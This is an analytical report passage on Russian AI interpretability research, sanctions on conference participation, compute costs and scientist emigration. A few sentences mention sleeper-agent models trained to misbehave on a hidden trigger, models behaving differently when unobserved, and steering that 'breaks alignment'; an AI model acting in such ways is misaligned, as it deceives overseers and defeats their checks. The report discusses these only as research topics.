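The most striking gain is from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, but that test has only 30 problems, so the gain is four more correct answers (20 instead of 16). It is also the best result from several features, and the best of several noisy results usually looks better than it is. The MATH-500 gains have a similar problem, because the group had already used that test to choose the features. Six features raised the score on all three tests, which would be surprising if steering had no effect. But every comparison uses the same unsteered run, and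 if that run scored low by chance, all the features would look good.

The paper's abstract is also easy to misread, because the 2.2-point improvement and the 20.5% longer reasoning it reports come from different features, 4395 and 16778. Feature 61104, which did best on AIME, made the reasoning slightly shorter on all three tests, so longer reasoning can't explain the largest gain.

Galichin and colleagues also tested whether the 46 features exist in a model not trained to reason. They trained a new SAE on the base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, then continued training the SAE in stages, switching to the reasoning model, to reasoning text, or to both. They counted a feature as present if the new SAE had one pointing in nearly the same direction. They found none of the features with the base model on ordinary text, and 4% when that model processed reasoning text. With both the reasoning model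 and reasoning text, they found 51% or 60%, depending on which they switched first. This is decent evidence that training a model to reason changes something the SAE can detect, although the method missed 40% of the features even under the best conditions.

### What researchers at Berkeley found in the same SAE

The Moscow group posted its code on GitHub, and American researchers were soon using its SAE, which it had developed under a Russian government grant. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang et al., 2026) tested it alongside SAEs for other models, including Google's. The US Army and the Office of Naval Research helped fund this work.

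The Berkeley researchers suspected that so-called reasoning features detect typical words, such as "wait", and not reasoning itself. They used a simple model to explain why an SAE might prefer the words. Suppose the activity during reasoning is

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a verbal cue that turns up in most reasoning, and $g$ is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, spread over $k-1$ further directions. Even if the dictionary contains exactly the right directions, the sparsity penalty shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than that to zero. The cue has all its strength in one coefficient, so it can easily survive. The varied part has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ in each direction. The more directions it covers, the smaller each coefficient becomes, until the penalty removes nearly all of it. The researchers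 offer this as a motivation for their experiments and not as a full account of how SAEs train.

They chose the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. For each feature, they inserted a few of the words that activate it most into ordinary text and measured how much its activity changed relative to its usual variation between texts. In the Moscow SAE, 77 of the 100 features chosen using one collection of reasoning text responded noticeably, as did 59 of the 100 chosen using another. These totals include effects as small as a fifth of the usual variation, and they count each feature's largest response across the different ways of inserting words. Large effects appeared in 46 and 25 features, respectively.

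For features that passed this test, the researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples. The model proposed a pattern that the feature might detect, then wrote text that contained the pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrased passages of real reasoning to remove the pattern. A feature failed if it was strongly active on the imitation and barely active on the paraphrase. The researchers examined 20 features of the Moscow SAE from each collection and found no genuine reasoning features among them, nor among all 248 features they examined across every model. Many detected openings like "Let's break down" or the formal phrasing of textbook problems.

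These results considerably weaken the Moscow paper's interpretation but don't directly refute it. Ma and colleagues didn't select features with ReasonScore, which at least excludes features tied to a single word, so they may not have tested many of the Moscow group's 46. They also describe their definition of a reasoning feature as strict. None of their 248 candidates met it, possibly because reasoning is spread over many features and no single one could. They steered only three features, all in a Gemma model. Two lowered accuracy on AIME and the third left it unchanged, which is weak evidence about feature 61104 in a different model.

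ReasonScore seems especially open to their objection, since it starts from a list of words. The factor $H_i$ filters out features that detect a single word, but not features that detect hesitant expressions in general. Better scores under steering don't rule out the objection either, because other researchers have improved results on these tests just by adding words like "wait" to a model's written reasoning. A feature that only makes the model write such words might therefore help too.

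The dispute suggests that Russian researchers are able to work with this material. Researchers outside Russia are also arguing about what SAE features mean, and a Moscow group's SAE was good enough for a Berkeley group to use in that argument.

### Where the inputs came from

Most of what the Moscow group needed came from American or Chinese organisations:

| Input | Use in the study | Origin |
|---|---|---|
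| DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B | The model under study | China, built on an American model |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Comparison with a base model | Meta, United States |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Ordinary conversations for training the SAE | Academic project begun at Berkeley |
| OpenThoughts-114k | Reasoning text for training and scoring | Open project, using DeepSeek-R1's output |
| SlimPajama | Ordinary text for the base model | Cerebras, United States |
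| Google Books word counts | Removing common words | Google, United States |
| SAE training settings | Training the SAE | Anthropic, United States |
| Step-by-step comparison of models | Tracing when features appear | Anthropic, United States |
| GPT-4o | Describing the effects of steering | OpenAI, United States |
| Procedure for labelling features automatically | Instructions for using GPT-4o | An earlier group that included two of the authors |
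| ReasonScore | Finding reasoning features | The authors, adapting a published score |

Anthropic doesn't offer its models in Russia and supports export controls on chips, yet this study relies on its methods more than on any other company's. In a short note published in April 2024, Anthropic described how its researchers train SAEs, and the Moscow group adopted the settings. The SAE learned from 4,096 tokens at a time. The sparsity penalty rose from zero to its full value over the first 5% of training, and the size of the adjustments to the weights fell to zero over the last 20%. Researchers often pass on details like these only in conversation, but the Moscow group could read them in Anthropic's note. Without them, the group could have found workable values by trial and error, but each failed attempt would have taken up to a full training run.

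GPT-4o is the only input in the table whose owner doesn't offer it in Russia, so the group presumably reached it through a foreign account or an intermediary. It was also among the easiest inputs to do without, because the researchers had already read the passages for the 46 features themselves and an open-weight model could have done the rest.

University researchers in most countries borrow this much, relying on a few companies for models and on each other for methods. The Berkeley group, for example, used a Chinese company's model, Google's SAEs and the Moscow group's SAE. But a Russian group has fewer alternatives if others stop publishing, since it can't easily send a student to intern at Anthropic. It could keep using what it had already downloaded, though its work would probably fall behind as the rest of the field moved to methods it couldn't read about.

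### What the SAE cost to make

The conference paper gives no hardware or running time, but its other details allow an estimate. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The group needed only the model's activity up to layer 19 of 32, so it could skip the remaining layers. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and an SAE with 65,536 features on a list of 4,096 numbers has about 540 million parameters. For 1 billion tokens, the total is

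$$2 \cdot \tfrac{19}{32} \cdot (8\times10^9) \cdot 10^9 + 6 \cdot (5.4\times10^8) \cdot 10^9 \approx 1.3\times10^{19}$$

An Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor from 2020, can perform at most about $3.1\times10^{14}$ such operations a second. At 40% of that speed, which is reasonable for well-written software, one A100 could have produced the main SAE in about 28 hours.

The full study took more computing time. Comparing the base and reasoning models required training another SAE from scratch and running four continuations, each on 30% of the tokens, bringing the total to about four days. The steering tests also required the model to generate long answers to hundreds of problems for dozens of features, and generating text uses a processor much less efficiently than processing existing text. Allowing for this, for SAEs on other layers and for failed attempts, a few weeks on one A100 seems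 a fair guess for the whole project. Ma and colleagues also used a single A100, and their tests took about three hours for each combination of model, layer and text.

American chip controls do very little to stop research on this scale. The United States has required a licence to send A100s to Russia since 2022, but a university needs only one, which it could have bought before the controls, bought through a reseller in another country or rented abroad. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory could probably train the main SAE in a few days. Remote computing power just below the threshold in the November 2026 rule could in principle do the same calculations in under a minute.

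A government that wanted to slow Russian capabilities while leaving interpretability alone could therefore achieve much of that simply by limiting the number of chips Russia gets. The estimate also undermines the objection that chip controls deprive safety research abroad of compute, at least for small models. The compute needed rises roughly in proportion to the size of the model. One SAE for a model a hundred times larger might take a hundred A100-days, and the model would need many processors just to hold its weights. Most university groups could not manage this, but a company able to train such a model could.

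### Matching features across layers

The T-Tech group works on a different problem. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer of a model, and each SAE numbers its features independently. In Gemma 2, for instance, feature 14548 at layer 24 corresponds to feature 9592 at layer 23, but the numbers don't show this.

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov proposed a way to match them in a paper for ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. If the columns of $D^{(A)}$ are the feature directions at layer $A$, and those of $D^{(B)}$ are the directions at layer $B$, their method looks for the reordering $P$ that minimises

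$$\lVert D^{(B)} - D^{(A)}P \rVert^2$$

Matching the features needs only the SAEs' weights and no text. From the middle of the model onwards, a large proportion of features had a close match in the previous layer. The researchers could use these matches to skip a layer with only a slight loss in the model's performance.

A one-to-one matching can't show where new features come from, so a follow-up paper for ICML 2025 dropped that restriction. In Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, the researchers take a feature with direction $f$ and compare it with every feature at three earlier points. One is the output of the previous layer. The others are the outputs of the two parts of the current layer: attention, which moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token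 separately. For each point $P$, they record the best match:

$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \left( f \cdot d_k^{(P)} \right)$$

where all directions have length 1. If only the previous layer has a good match, the feature probably passed through unchanged. If only attention or the MLP has one, the current layer probably created it. Good matches in both places suggest that the layer modified an existing feature, and sometimes there is no good match at all. Repeating the comparison layer by layer produces a "flow graph" of the feature's history. For one particle-physics feature, the graph begins around layer 7 with experiments and measurements and moves towards theoretical ideas such as symmetries in later layers.

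The group tested whether one feature causes another by removing the supposed predecessor and checking whether the later feature disappeared, since similar directions alone don't prove causation. Choosing the best match generally worked much better than choosing at random from the top five, although the two methods did about equally well for attention and the MLP. The researchers then used the graphs to steer the model, amplifying or suppressing related features in several layers at once to bring a topic into its text or keep it out.

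Other researchers had found that steering strongly with a feature for London made a model write only about fashion shows and art exhibitions there. The T-Tech group also used a flow graph to trace this feature back and found that its main theme in earlier layers was fashion. The label "London" therefore described only part of the feature, which may explain the steering result.

This work relied on published tools even more directly than the AIRI study. Laptev and colleagues ran their main experiments on Google's Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope's SAEs, took feature descriptions from Neuronpedia, and repeated some tests with Llama Scope, a similar collection for Meta's Llama. T-Tech could download Gemma Scope, which, going by DeepMind's estimate, took about 5,000 times as much computing power to make as AIRI's main SAE.

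The matching method doesn't work on Gemma Scope's attention SAEs, because they describe a point in the model where the list has 2,048 numbers instead of 2,304. The group therefore trained its own attention SAEs for every layer, following Google's published procedure. The researchers evidently see themselves as part of the alignment field, since they also posted a summary of both papers on its main public forum and discussed there what the work might contribute to alignment.

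### Teaching students

Students in Moscow can learn these methods from people who have used them. Dontsov and Tutubalina, who co-wrote the AIRI paper, have given a lecture at HSE University. Their slides, *Intro to Mechanistic Interpretability*, start with why a model has to pack many more features into its activity than it has units, then cover the SAE's training objective and newer variants. One variant, OrtSAE, discourages the features' directions from overlapping by adding a term to the loss that averages each feature's largest cosine similarity to any other feature.

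The examples, well known from Anthropic's work, include features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and sycophancy. The slides also show how to amplify an honesty feature, with the warning that this makes a model more honest only "to some extent". The second half covers circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a task, such as adding numbers or continuing a repeated sequence. On the final slides, the lecturers invite students to work with them on interpretability techniques, steering and chain-of-thought faithfulness, or whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects how it reached its answer.

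A single lecture doesn't create a research community. The invitation to join the group is probably more important than the slides, because students who join can learn what the papers leave out, such as how to recognise a failing SAE early in training. Students who can't easily go abroad can learn this locally.

### What publication counts can show

Individual papers show that some Russians can do this research, but not how much attention it gets compared with the rest of AI. One way to measure that is to divide a country's share of the world's AI safety papers by its share of all AI papers. A result above 1 would mean that the country specialises in safety, and a result below 1 that it neglects safety.

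The best source is the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. For 2019 to 2024, ETO attributes 21% of English-language AI safety articles to the United States and 12% to China. For AI as a whole, the shares are 14% and 25%. Relative to its total AI output, the United States therefore publishes roughly three times as much on safety as China does.

Russia, Iran and North Korea are not in the safety ranking, which lists only the top ten countries. Each should therefore have fewer safety articles than Japan, which is tenth with 931. This isn't enough to calculate their ratios, or even to show that they are low. On these figures, a country with 30,000 AI articles and just under 931 on safety would have a ratio of about 1. Russia does have a substantial body of AI research. CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, analysed 7,095 English-language Russian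 papers from 2010 to 2018, but most of the current work on alignment came later.

Even exact ratios for the three states would need careful handling, because a high ratio might reflect an interest in security more than in alignment. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that the project defines AI safety very broadly, including security and related concerns, and that a machine-learning model sorts the papers, with some errors. A Russian paper on protecting image classifiers from tampering could count as safety although it has little to do with an AI system's goals.

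The counts also leave out articles without an English title or abstract. This could raise or lower the ratio, depending on which subjects researchers publish only in Russian or Persian. For example, if safety researchers write for international conferences more often than people who apply AI in local industry, the counts would overstate a country's interest in safety. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) also notes that the data assign authors to the country where they work, not the one they come from. A Russian researcher who takes a job in Amsterdam therefore stops adding to Russia's total.

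### Which subjects are missing

The Moscow papers cover only part of what alignment researchers study. AIRI's paper is about how a model reasons, and T-Tech's are about how features develop and how to control a model's topics. Neither group's papers address two problems close to the centre of alignment: whether a model might behave well during testing and differently afterwards, and how people could supervise a system that is better than they are at a task. Others in Russia may study these problems, since a handful of papers shows only what two capable groups chose to work on.

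Lack of access to methods doesn't explain the choice of topic. To trace how features appear during training, Galichin and colleagues in Moscow used a technique that Anthropic had developed to examine "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when they encounter a hidden trigger. The Moscow group applied it to mathematical reasoning instead. A shortage of chips is not a convincing explanation either, since researchers can train small sleeper agents, or have a small model supervise a somewhat larger one, on modest hardware.

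Researchers have other reasons to study reasoning. It was the most discussed development in language models when the group began, and a method that raises test scores appeals to employers and funders. The paper falls somewhere between interpretability and capability methods, because its main experiment uses an understanding of the model to make it answer more questions correctly. It is therefore weaker evidence of interest in alignment than its subject might suggest.

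The same people have also done work that is harder to explain by commercial interest. Dontsov and Tutubalina tell their students that steering "breaks alignment" and cite *The Rogue Scalpel*, which argues that steering, a technique the group itself promotes, can compromise a model's safety. Five of the AIRI study's seven authors wrote that paper with one other researcher. The paper and the offer to supervise students on whether a model's written reasoning is faithful suggest that some of these researchers are interested in safety for its own sake, even if the larger problems of deception and oversight have not been their main subject.

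## Conferences and peer review

A researcher in Moscow can read nearly every paper from the leading AI conferences without attending. People still compete to present there because specialists review each paper and point out its mistakes. Acceptance also impresses employers and funders, partly because it is hard to get. ICML 2026 in Seoul accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions, according to Kommersant's *Рекорды, робототехника и эффективность* (2026).

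More than 20,000 people attended the conference in Seoul, which included nearly 6,000 posters and 44 workshops (smaller meetings on a single subject). Presenters stand beside posters summarizing their work and talk to whoever stops, including some people who have tried the same method and know where it fails. Much of the conversation at these events is about work that won't be published for months. Companies come to recruit, and NeurIPS (2026) runs a careers site alongside its conference.

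Russian institutions value these conferences highly. Skoltech (2026) advertises more than 300 papers at top-rated AI conferences since 2020, and AIRI's *Results 2024* reports 17 at NeurIPS that year.

### The NeurIPS rule of March 2026

On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS released the handbook for its December conference. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), the handbook stated that the NeurIPS Foundation could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations. To show authors which organisations this covered, the handbook linked to a search tool run by the Treasury's OFAC.

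Besides the SDN list, the tool covers a list of Chinese companies, including Huawei and SenseTime, whose shares Americans may not buy. That restriction doesn't stop an American from reviewing a paper by a Huawei engineer, but anyone who followed the link would have thought that NeurIPS had excluded Huawei.

Chinese scientific bodies responded within days, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026). On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and to refuse to work for it. The federation also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences. The Chinese Association of Automation joined the boycott the next day. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped accepting applications for funding to attend, and said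 it would no longer count NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative work in its evaluations.

Some researchers elsewhere also objected. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) quotes Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, who refused to review papers for NeurIPS despite having no connection to a listed institution or a sanctioned country.

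NeurIPS apologised on 27 March, soon after CAST's announcement, as Baptista reported for Reuters. It blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, replaced the link and said that it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations. This explanation is plausible, because the broader tool made little legal sense as a test of who could submit, but the boycott probably hastened the correction. NeurIPS received more than 21,500 submissions in 2025 and relies on volunteers to review them, so it could hardly do without its Chinese reviewers.

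Under the rule that remained, set out in *Institutional Eligibility*, NeurIPS will not accept or publish a submission from an SDN, or from any person or institution that it "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". NeurIPS treats peer review, editing and publishing as services that US law forbids it to provide to them. Organisations that appear only on the US government's "Non-SDN" lists may submit. The page also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department, which suggests it was written in some haste.

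Global Times quotes almost the same sentence about SDNs from the original handbook. If the quotation is accurate, NeurIPS changed the link much more than the wording. The sources also disagree about how new the restriction was. Caixin describes the handbook as the first explicit connection between submissions and sanctions, but Baptista writes that NeurIPS already barred SDNs. NeurIPS says the policy matches its past practice and that of ACM and IEEE, the two main professional societies in computing. One Russian researcher said on social media that sanctions had affected several Russian teams since NeurIPS 2025, so enforcement may have begun before most authors knew of the rule.

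### Who could submit again

The correction helped Chinese companies on American lists other than the SDN list. It did not help Chinese organisations on the SDN list, which number about 873 according to *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026). The China Computer Federation had demanded equal rights for all institutions, which would have included Russian ones, but NeurIPS met that demand only for organisations not on the SDN list.

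Several of the Russian institutions that do interpretability research are SDNs. The table gives their status along with recent conferences where their researchers took part or had papers:

| Institution | On the US SDN list? | Recent conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Skoltech | Yes, since August 2022 | AAAI 2026, ICML 2026 |
| Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) | Yes, since August 2022 | EMNLP 2026 |
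| Sber | Yes, since April 2022 | AAAI 2026, ICML 2026, EMNLP 2026 |
| T-Bank | Yes, since July 2023, as Tinkoff Bank | ICML 2025 (through T-Tech), ICML 2026, EMNLP 2026 |
| HSE University | Unconfirmed; the EU has sanctioned its rector | AAAI 2026, ICLR 2026, ICML 2026 |
| AIRI | Unconfirmed | AAAI 2026, ICML 2026 |
| ISP RAS | Unconfirmed | AAAI 2026 |

An institution described as "unconfirmed" may still be under sanctions. The U.S. Treasury often adds organisations to its sanctions list in large batches. On 23 August 2024, for example, it targeted more than 60 Russian technology and defence companies, some of them working on AI. It also treats a company as blocked if SDNs own at least half of it, even if the company isn't on the list. Sber's AI division therefore can't avoid the restrictions by submitting under its own name, while T-Tech's position depends on who owns it.

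On a plain reading of the rules, NeurIPS would have to refuse the AIRI group's study of reasoning features because some of its authors work at Skoltech and Sber, but AAAI, an American association, published it in 2026. Kommersant's *Из России с оптимизацией* (2026) describes another such paper, by researchers from Sber, MIPT, T-Bank's parent company and Innopolis University, at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing.

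NeurIPS has explained how it reads the law, and its reading is stricter than the practice of several similar conferences. This difference doesn't show that AAAI, ICML or EMNLP broke the law. Their organisers may consider peer review exempt as part of publishing information, or may treat authors as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers. They may also have a licence, or may never have checked whether they need one.

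It is also sometimes unclear who counts as "affiliated". The word is easy to apply to a professor employed by Skoltech, but harder to apply to someone who finished a doctorate there last year and now works at a university in Serbia. NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to keep an up-to-date public record of their jobs and education on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions. Organisers use the last three years of this record to avoid assigning a paper to its author's colleagues for review. The record would also show them many connections to SDNs that an author had left off the paper.

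The rule does not exclude whole countries. Researchers at Iranian and Russian universities that are not on the SDN list can apparently submit papers. It is still unclear how many papers from Russian or Iranian institutions NeurIPS accepted for December 2026.

### The paper ICLR accepted and then rejected

The best-documented case of a Russian paper losing its place at a conference is *cadrille* (Kolodiazhnyi, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025), at ICLR. The paper presents a model trained to turn scans, pictures or written descriptions of an object into code for an editable engineering design. It is capability research with no obvious connection to alignment.

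Machine Heart's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions* (2026), a Chinese news report based on social media posts, says four of the five reviewers scored the paper 8 and the other scored it 6. On 26 January 2026, ICLR accepted it as an oral presentation, an honour given to few papers. On 18 April, days before the conference in Rio de Janeiro, the organisers rejected it because of sanctions.

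According to Machine Heart, the organisers had noticed that the authors worked at RAIRI, the Russian Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. RAIRI appears to be a Specially Designated National (SDN) under US sanctions. A sanctions-screening page, *Russian Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences* (2026), matches it to the SDN list and first recorded it on the day of the Treasury's August 2024 action.

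However, RAIRI is easy to confuse with AIRI. A version of the preprint gives the authors' institute only as "AXXX, Moscow", which looks like a disguised name. One of the listed authors, Vladislav Kurenkov, leads a research group at AIRI, according to Kommersant's *Кнут, пряник и галлюцинации* (2026). Machine Heart, its sources or ICLR may have mixed up the two institutes. ICLR could also have had another reason, such as a connection between AIRI and an SDN. Without a public statement from ICLR, the case is good evidence that a Russian team can lose its place because of sanctions, but poor evidence that AIRI itself is on the list.

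The authors lost the talk and the credit for an oral presentation at ICLR, but they had already received their reviews, and the preprint and code remained public. Kurenkov seems to have gone to Rio anyway, since Kommersant interviewed him as one of the scientists who attended and published his photographs. ICLR also kept other Russian work in its programme, including papers from HSE.

### Earlier disputes about peer review

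American organisers have argued about this law for more than twenty years. An OFAC ruling once required journals to get the government's permission before editing papers from countries under a trade embargo. According to The Transmitter, OFAC reversed the ruling in 2004, which allowed IEEE's journals to continue reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. The reversal suggests that peer review is not always a forbidden service. But it concerned authors in embargoed countries, and a conference's lawyers could reasonably hesitate to apply it to an institution that the Treasury has named individually.

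IEEE faced a similar problem in May 2019, when it stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers just after the Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List. The China Computer Federation protested, and IEEE reversed the decision within weeks, after the Commerce Department clarified that its export controls allowed Huawei staff to review. *When politics invades the lab* (2026) presents this as a precedent for the NeurIPS dispute but wrongly attributes IEEE's concern to OFAC's rules. The episode is a good parallel for the Chinese companies that NeurIPS excluded by mistake, but it gives little help to Skoltech, because the rules about dealing with SDNs are different and much broader.

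In both years the organisers or the government backed down after looking more closely at the law. Yasser Roudi, a physicist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should say whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption. OFAC can license dealings with SDNs, so a conference that wanted to review Skoltech's papers could apply for a licence. Some researchers have suggested moving the NeurIPS Foundation out of the United States. That would remove one legal problem, but American reviewers and companies would still have to obey American sanctions.

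Conference organisers reacted to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in different ways. As Orlova notes, the International Mathematical Union cancelled the congress it had planned to hold in St Petersburg in July 2022. It moved the talks online, so the main loss was to Russia as host. Moving a congress online deprives local students of a chance to meet foreign mathematicians, but nobody has to check where an author works.

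### Visas and fees

An eligible author still has to get to the conference. Roudi, who was born in Iran, has never attended NeurIPS, partly because getting an American visa takes him so long. He has a post in London, and a doctoral student in Tehran would have even more trouble getting a visa.

Conferences have made this somewhat easier by meeting in more places. In 2025 NeurIPS had a site in Mexico City, and RTU MIREA, a Moscow university, sent a professor connected with an accepted paper on solving puzzles such as Rubik's cubes (RTU MIREA, 2025). The 2026 conference is in Sydney, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris. American entry bans prevent most Iranians from attending in Atlanta. Russians need visas for all three cities, but they could enter Brazil for ICLR without one.

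Paying the registration fee can also be difficult. Conferences usually require at least one author of each accepted paper to register, and Russian and Iranian bank cards don't work abroad. A co-author in Zurich can pay for the team, as long as the money doesn't come from an SDN, but a team based entirely in Moscow needs someone with a foreign account. If the authors' employer is an SDN, an American organiser can't simply accept a transfer from it, even if the organiser believes it is allowed to review the paper.

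These obstacles haven't generally isolated Russian researchers. Yandex Research's *Papers accepted to ICML 2026* (2026) lists eight papers from the Russian search company's research group, and HSE University's *Speed, Precision, and Self-Correction* (2026) describes several HSE projects that won special recognition in Seoul. AIRI's director, Ivan Oseledets, says in an interview with Sklyuev (*Иван Оселедец*, 2026) that Russian scientists aren't isolated, but that sanctions often get in the way of their work. If some venues are closed, he wants Russians to organise their own and invite foreign researchers. Oseledets has an interest in presenting AIRI as internationally connected, but the conference programmes broadly support his account.

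### Whether safety researchers lose more

The NeurIPS rule, like sanctions law in general, applies regardless of a paper's subject. If exclusion hurts safety research more than other research, it must be because safety researchers depend more on what conferences provide.

Alignment and interpretability research may well depend more on criticism than capability research does. A company can often tell without reviewers whether a capability method works. T-Bank, for example, told Kommersant that a language model trained with a method it presented at EMNLP now handles half the traffic on its internal platform. Interpretability results are easier to misread, and it took specialists at Berkeley to question the AIRI group's reasoning features. But they needed only the group's sparse autoencoder to do so, not a meeting at a conference.

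An engineer in Moscow who works on training methods can get advice or a job from large teams at Sber, Yandex and T-Bank. Someone who studies whether models behave differently when nobody is watching has far fewer colleagues nearby. For that person, a workshop of a hundred specialists could be worth more than the main conference, and it would be hard to reproduce in Moscow if most of them couldn't or wouldn't come. Oseledets's proposal therefore suits capability research better.

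Much alignment research circulates on public forums and company websites instead of at conferences. A Russian safety researcher who loses access to NeurIPS can still share an idea with many of the people best qualified to judge it.

The known cases don't show whether exclusion harms safety research more than capability research. The paper ICLR rejected was capability work, as are most of the Russian papers that conferences still accept. Russia has many more capability researchers than safety researchers, so they probably lose more papers in total. But exclusion probably harms each person in safety more, mainly because they have fewer other ways to learn the work and find a job in it.

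MATS, a fellowship, brings newcomers to Berkeley or London for several months to do a project with an experienced alignment researcher. Fellows learn how to choose a problem and when to abandon a failing experiment, and they meet people who are hiring. There are several such programmes, but each has few places, so a single refusal matters more to an applicant than one rejected paper.

Under US sanctions, Russian nationality alone doesn't bar an applicant from an American programme. Accepting someone who works for Sber or studies at Skoltech is harder, because the programme's lawyers might regard the training as a service to an SDN. Accepting someone who lives in Iran is harder still, because US sanctions restrict services to the whole country, with some exceptions for education. Programmes can also set stricter rules than the law requires, and a small charity may prefer that to paying for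 legal advice on one applicant.

Even a successful applicant may need a visa and a way to receive the stipend. An American organisation can't freely send money to an account at Sber or T-Bank, where many Russians bank. A remote programme avoids the visa problem, and an unpaid remote programme avoids both problems, but participants miss the informal contact that makes a residential fellowship valuable. Programmes can most easily accept Russians or Iranians who have already emigrated, have a foreign bank account and no longer work for a listed institution.

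## Emigration after 2022 and Russia's turn to China

Thousands of scientists left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. They took with them knowledge they had never written down, and the students they would have taught in Moscow now have to learn from someone else. But emigrants can keep in touch, and a scientist now in Paris may tell former colleagues in Moscow things they couldn't have learned from papers. Whether Russia loses or gains knowledge overall depends on who left and how freely they can talk to the people who stayed.

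### Counting the scientists

Orlova's range of 6,000 to 10,000 departed scientists comes from sociologists' preliminary estimates, and she calls it "virtually impossible" to establish the true scale. She adds, without giving a source or method, that about 30% of the staff in some laboratories at top universities have changed their academic affiliation. Moving from one Moscow university to another also changes someone's affiliation, so the figure doesn't mean that 30% went abroad.

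Another 30% figure, which measures something different, comes from Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024). It used ORCID, a database in which researchers record their own jobs. It seems that about 10% of Russian researchers who changed jobs went abroad in a typical year before the war, and 30% in 2022. The article is ambiguous, and a review by Re: Russia (2024) took it to mean that 10% of all Russian scientists on ORCID moved to foreign institutions every year. That can't be right, because ORCID listed over 130,000 researchers at Russian institutions and the newspaper found only about 600 who had left since 2022.

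The newspaper raised its estimate to 1,600 to allow for people who update their records late. It then added 900 who had lost a Russian post, listed a new country without an employer, or deleted their Russian jobs from their records. The total of 2,500 leaves out anyone who never registered, but some of the 900 may have hidden a Russian connection without leaving the country.

Lovakov (2025), in *The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers*, used Scopus data and counted researchers as having moved when the country listed most often in their papers changed. By this measure, Russia lost about 0.8% of its active researchers a year from 2022 to 2024. Computer science, physics and mathematics were among the worst-affected fields. HSE University gives an official total of 338,900 researchers in 2023. An annual loss of 0.8% of that total would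 be about 8,000 researchers over three years, in the middle of Orlova's range. The comparison is rough because many people in the official total publish nothing that Scopus indexes.

The highest estimate comes from *Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026), which used OpenAlex, an open index of publications, to count over 5,500 scholars who left Russia and published abroad in 2023 alone. The figure is hard to interpret because the paper's stated definition of a departed scholar excludes anyone who published from a Russian institution in 2014 or later. That would rule out almost everyone who left because of the 2022 invasion, so the yearly counts presumably follow some other rule.

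Official migration statistics, by contrast, show small net gains of people with research degrees, 188 in 2022 and 324 in 2023, according to HSE. These statistics depend on people registering their moves, and many Russians who emigrate stay registered at home. The president of the Russian Academy of Sciences has also said that scholars are returning in large numbers. Goble (2025) contrasts this claim with research from HSE, apparently Lovakov's, which found that departures had slowed since 2022 but that the country was still losing researchers. Goble reports that the HSE research puts the emigration on the same scale as during the Soviet collapse, while Orlova thinks it is much smaller than in the 1990s.

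### Developers, and the missing figure for AI

Estimates for software workers are much larger. Russia's digital minister, Maxut Shadayev, said in 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left the country. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Code running out* (2023) reports that he also said 80% of them still worked for the Russian market from abroad. He had an interest in making the loss look manageable, and most of these people write commercial software and do no research.

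*Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (Wachs, 2022) followed a narrower group: 15,543 very active GitHub users whom an earlier project had located in Russia in February 2021. Wachs checked their profiles again in June and November 2022. By November, 11.1% listed a new country, compared with 2.8% of users from ten nearby countries. Another 13.2% had deleted their location or replaced it with something uninformative, such as "the moon", compared with 2.4% in the other countries. Some of these people had probably left, while others may not have wanted foreign clients to know that they were still in Russia. GitHub doesn't verify locations, so a few of the 11.1% may not have moved either.

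The developers who left had been more active and better connected than those who stayed:

| Before the war | Listed a new country | Still listed Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Average code contributions, 2019–2020 | 418 | 301 |
| Median code contributions, 2019–2020 | 204 | 171 |
| Average number of collaborators in Russia | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Had a collaborator abroad | 43.0% | 24.3% |

"Collaborator" here means someone who contributed to the same project, which may involve little direct contact. Wachs also measured how far the network of Russian developers would break up without the emigrants, using

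$$H = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $N$ is the number of developers and $p_i$ is the proportion in the $i$-th cluster, with no links between clusters. $H$ is 0 if everyone belongs to one cluster and 1 if nobody has any links. Removing the emigrants gave a value 5.6 standard deviations above the average for 1,000 random removals of the same size. The people who left had therefore held together groups that otherwise had little to do with each other. They also accounted for about a fifth of Russian developers' links to other countries.

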